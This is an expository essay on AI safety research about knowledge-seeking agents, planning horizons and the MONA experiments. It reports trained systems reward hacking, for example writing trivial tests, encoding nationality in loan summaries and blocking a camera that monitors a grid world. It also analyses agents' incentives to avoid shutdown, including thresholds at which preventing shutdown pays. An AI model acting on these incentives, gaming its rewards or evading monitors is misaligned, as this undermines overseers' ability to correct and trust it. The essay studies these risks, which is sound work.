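Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* introduces an idealized planning agent whose only goal is to explore its whole world optimally. Orseau places it between Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, and AIXI, an idealized agent that uses such predictions to maximize reward. He calls the knowledge-seeker completely autonomous because it needs no teacher to supply rewards, so in his sense an information objective does not make a system less of an agent.

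The first version suited only deterministic environments. In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau explains that it could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) traces this fault to maximizing entropy. The improved agent maximizes expected information gain over its lifetime, so it uses planned information gain with a fixed end.

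*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that the improved agent does not count noise as information and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. If the agent's model includes permanent shutdown, shutdown has the same structure as a trap because both end future information gains. One-step selection does not protect against traps. In Loxley and Sommer's two-state environment, an agent using it moved immediately to the state from which it could never return.

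Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compares knowledge-seeking with other objectives. Its idealized agents differ only in what they value and how they weight the future, and each has access to a "delusion box" that can replace its observations. The reward-seeker uses the box to give itself the maximum reward, and the prediction-seeker uses it to make its observations predictable. The knowledge-seeker avoids using the box constantly because it would hide the more complex world.

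Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agents' programs. Under simplifying assumptions, the reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive. The knowledge-seeker still explores, but the threat of death makes it "somewhat more timorous". Its horizon function weights only what it will know a fixed number of steps ahead, so it has a reason to survive until then. The arguments are mostly informal, as Ring and Orseau acknowledge, but they suggest that an information objective protects against self-deception without removing the reason to survive.

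Exploration does not always help an agent survive. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies reward-seeking agents that are guaranteed to eventually approach the best possible performance in any computable environment. Under an assumption about the environment, such an agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. The knowledge-seeker avoids traps because it takes into account the information gains it would lose, but an agent that has to try everything cannot always avoid them.

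### Discounting and open options

A patient planner often has a reason to keep its options open, even if its designers have not yet decided what it will value. Suppose one door leads to a single experiment, and another leads, one step later, to a choice of three. Each experiment's value is a random number between 0 and 1, and the planner knows all four values when it chooses a door. If the discount factor is $\gamma$, the second door is better in a fraction $0.75\gamma$ of cases, which is 75 percent without discounting, 68 percent at $\gamma = 0.9$, 38 percent at $\gamma = 0.5$, and none at $\gamma = 0$.

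*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) studies this kind of tendency across many possible reward functions. It also proves that if we start with any reward function and any discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, we can switch to any other discount factor in that range and find a different reward function with exactly the same optimal policies. This limits what we can infer from the discount factor.

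The corridor with the one-way door is an example. If the only reward is 1 point for reaching the state in which the cabinet is open, and the discount factor is 0.9, the values of the five places inside the corridor rise from 0.59 near the door to 0.9 at the far end. With a discount factor of 0.1, the values are the same if the open cabinet still earns 1 point and the five places, in order from the door, earn 0.525, 0.583, 0.648, 0.72 and 0.8. The planner still walks to the cabinet because the rewards now supply the foresight that the higher discount factor supplied before.

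The theorem excludes a discount factor of zero, but even then, rewards can make a system act as if it planned ahead. For example, an overseer might reward a one-step reward-seeker for each step toward the cabinet. To learn how far ahead a system's behavior reaches, an inspector therefore has to examine both its discount factor and how its scores were produced.

Results about optimal policies also do not directly describe trained systems, which are rarely optimal. A tendency across many reward functions does not show what one particular system will do. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the wider appeal to instrumental convergence, the idea that some means, such as power, are useful for a wide range of goals. The shutdown calculation above starts from a known objective, so it does not depend on that idea. But it does require that the system can prevent the shutdown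 and has a model that includes this option.

### What a one-step cap achieved in MONA

Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among the ways to make an AI agent less dangerous. Farquhar and colleagues test a version of this idea in their MONA experiments, with rewards other than information. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of its later usefulness, made without seeing what the action leads to. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want.

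In the first test, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first reward checked whether the test cases were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second reward easy to earn. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower reward but wrote better code. This pattern held across ten random seeds.

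In the second test, a model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more critically for some nationalities. It scored higher than any model could without using nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications. A model trained with MONA scored close to the maximum possible without using nationality, and its score did not change when the nationality was changed.

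A small grid world let Farquhar and colleagues test a wider range of horizons. An agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. With a long optimization horizon, the agent blocked the camera's view and pushed in both blocks. With a horizon of one step and accurate advice from the overseer, it pushed in one block, as intended. When they added noise to the advice, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, it did well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

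These results show that shortening the horizon during training can change what a network learns to set up for later. The problems were small, and the two language-model tests had only two steps per episode. None of the systems sought information, so the experiments do not show how an experiment selector with a capped horizon would behave.

A cap also does not prevent harm within a single step. In the programming test, a model could still write code that recognized the expected inputs and returned the expected outputs. For a scientific system, "take control of the telescope and observe the star" might count as one experiment with a high immediate gain. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable harm, but warn that this may severely restrict very capable systems. Their advice conflicts with the earlier remedy of combining several steps into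 one action, which puts some planning back inside the step.

### How a long horizon can return

Training can produce far-sighted behavior in a learner with a discount factor of zero. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test in which a learner can cooperate or defect at each step. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by one point. A learner that counts only the current reward should therefore always defect, even though always cooperating would earn half a point more per step.

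Ordinary learners with a discount factor of zero defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Their discount factor still gave no weight to the next step's reward, but the selection process copied learners whose earlier cooperation had raised their scores.

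A learner with a short horizon can sometimes forgo immediate reward even without an outer selection process. In three of five runs, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero settled on cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time, although defecting always gave more reward at the current step. The learner usually repeated its last action, so it mostly saw the good results of cooperating after cooperation and the bad results of defecting after defection. It could therefore fail to learn that defecting gave more immediate reward in both cases.

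As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its cooperation. This brought cooperation close to the normal level, though it still reached 20 percent in one setting. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training improved accuracy but also changed users' interests more, and the remedy did not work well there.

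A laboratory could create a similar selection process by accident. If it ran twenty versions of a one-step selector for a year and copied the ones whose experiments had taught it most, it would favor any version that happened to make useful preparations. Bengio and colleagues try to prevent such effects by fixing the training objective independently of events in the real world. Choosing among the trained versions by their real-world results would remove that protection.

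Learned scores can also lead a short-horizon AI to act like an agent. The Scientist AI's gain estimator learns from simulated outcomes of single experiments, so its targets contain no later gains. If a builder instead trained it on how productive past experiments had proved over ten years, it could score building a microscope highly. It could also score securing funding or exclusive access highly, if these had often come before productive years. Farquhar and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they replaced the overseer's prediction in the loan test with the result of letting a fixed model make the decision. Although the training still optimized one step at a time, the system again learned to hide nationality in its summaries.

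People can also extend the horizon. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. Repetition alone is not enough, because people who followed one-step suggestions about the coins would never pick up the key. The horizon becomes longer when people ask about a distant goal or plan the steps between experiments themselves. An institution that depends on the suggestions may also keep the system running and buy equipment for it, even though the system assigns no value to either.

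### Who should propose the instrument

A strict one-step cap makes a system less useful for science, because the system will not propose building an instrument that reveals nothing until it is finished. Hassoon and Dredze's theorem shows that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar loss using "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a mistake to experts and later proved brilliant. An overseer who did not understand such a move would not approve it in advance, nor would they approve an instrument whose use nobody yet understood.

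One reply is that people can plan the long-term program while the system scores single experiments. They can ask it hypothetical questions, such as how much the best experiment would reveal if a certain microscope existed. Suppose the microscope takes four months to build and would then settle a one-bit question in a month, while the existing probe yields at most 0.029 bits a month. Over the same five months, the probe would yield less than 0.15 bits, so people can see that the microscope is worth building without asking the system to plan.

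The objection to this arrangement is that people must think of the instrument first. If an instrument needs four of 20 possible components in a particular order, there are 116,280 sequences to ask about. The answers may also be least reliable for equipment that nobody has used. If people write a program to ask about every sequence and select the best, they have built a planner around the one-step system.

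The alternative is to let the system write a plan that it cannot carry out. It could find the right sequence of components itself, and people could examine the plan before acting on it. But Bengio and colleagues warn that asking for plans may bring back instrumental goals even without a formal reward. Sampling plans that are likely to succeed might resemble reward maximization, and a goal that is hard to reach within the safety rules might lead to plans that exploit loopholes in those rules. The system can also affect the world through its plans if people routinely carry them out.

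A plan that responds to results is also difficult to inspect. With ten experiments and two possible outcomes each, it has 1,023 decision points. Farquhar and colleagues describe an intermediate method that counts rewards over a fixed number of steps and leaves everything later to the overseer. A five-step limit would be enough for four builds and one measurement. But if every experiment yields the same amount of information, a five-step limit without discounting also makes it worthwhile to spend one step preventing a shutdown whose probability exceeds 25 percent. With twenty steps, the threshold falls to about 5 percent.

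If people can list the plausible instruments, the first arrangement is safer because they still decide on every preparatory action. If they cannot, a planning system may be the only one that finds the instrument, but a horizon long enough to allow useful preparations also allows unwanted ones. Bengio and colleagues would use a second instance of the Scientist AI to estimate the probability that a proposal causes harm, and block the proposal if that probability exceeds a set threshold. For a long plan, that guardrail would have to predict the effects of every branch, including steps that look harmless on their own.
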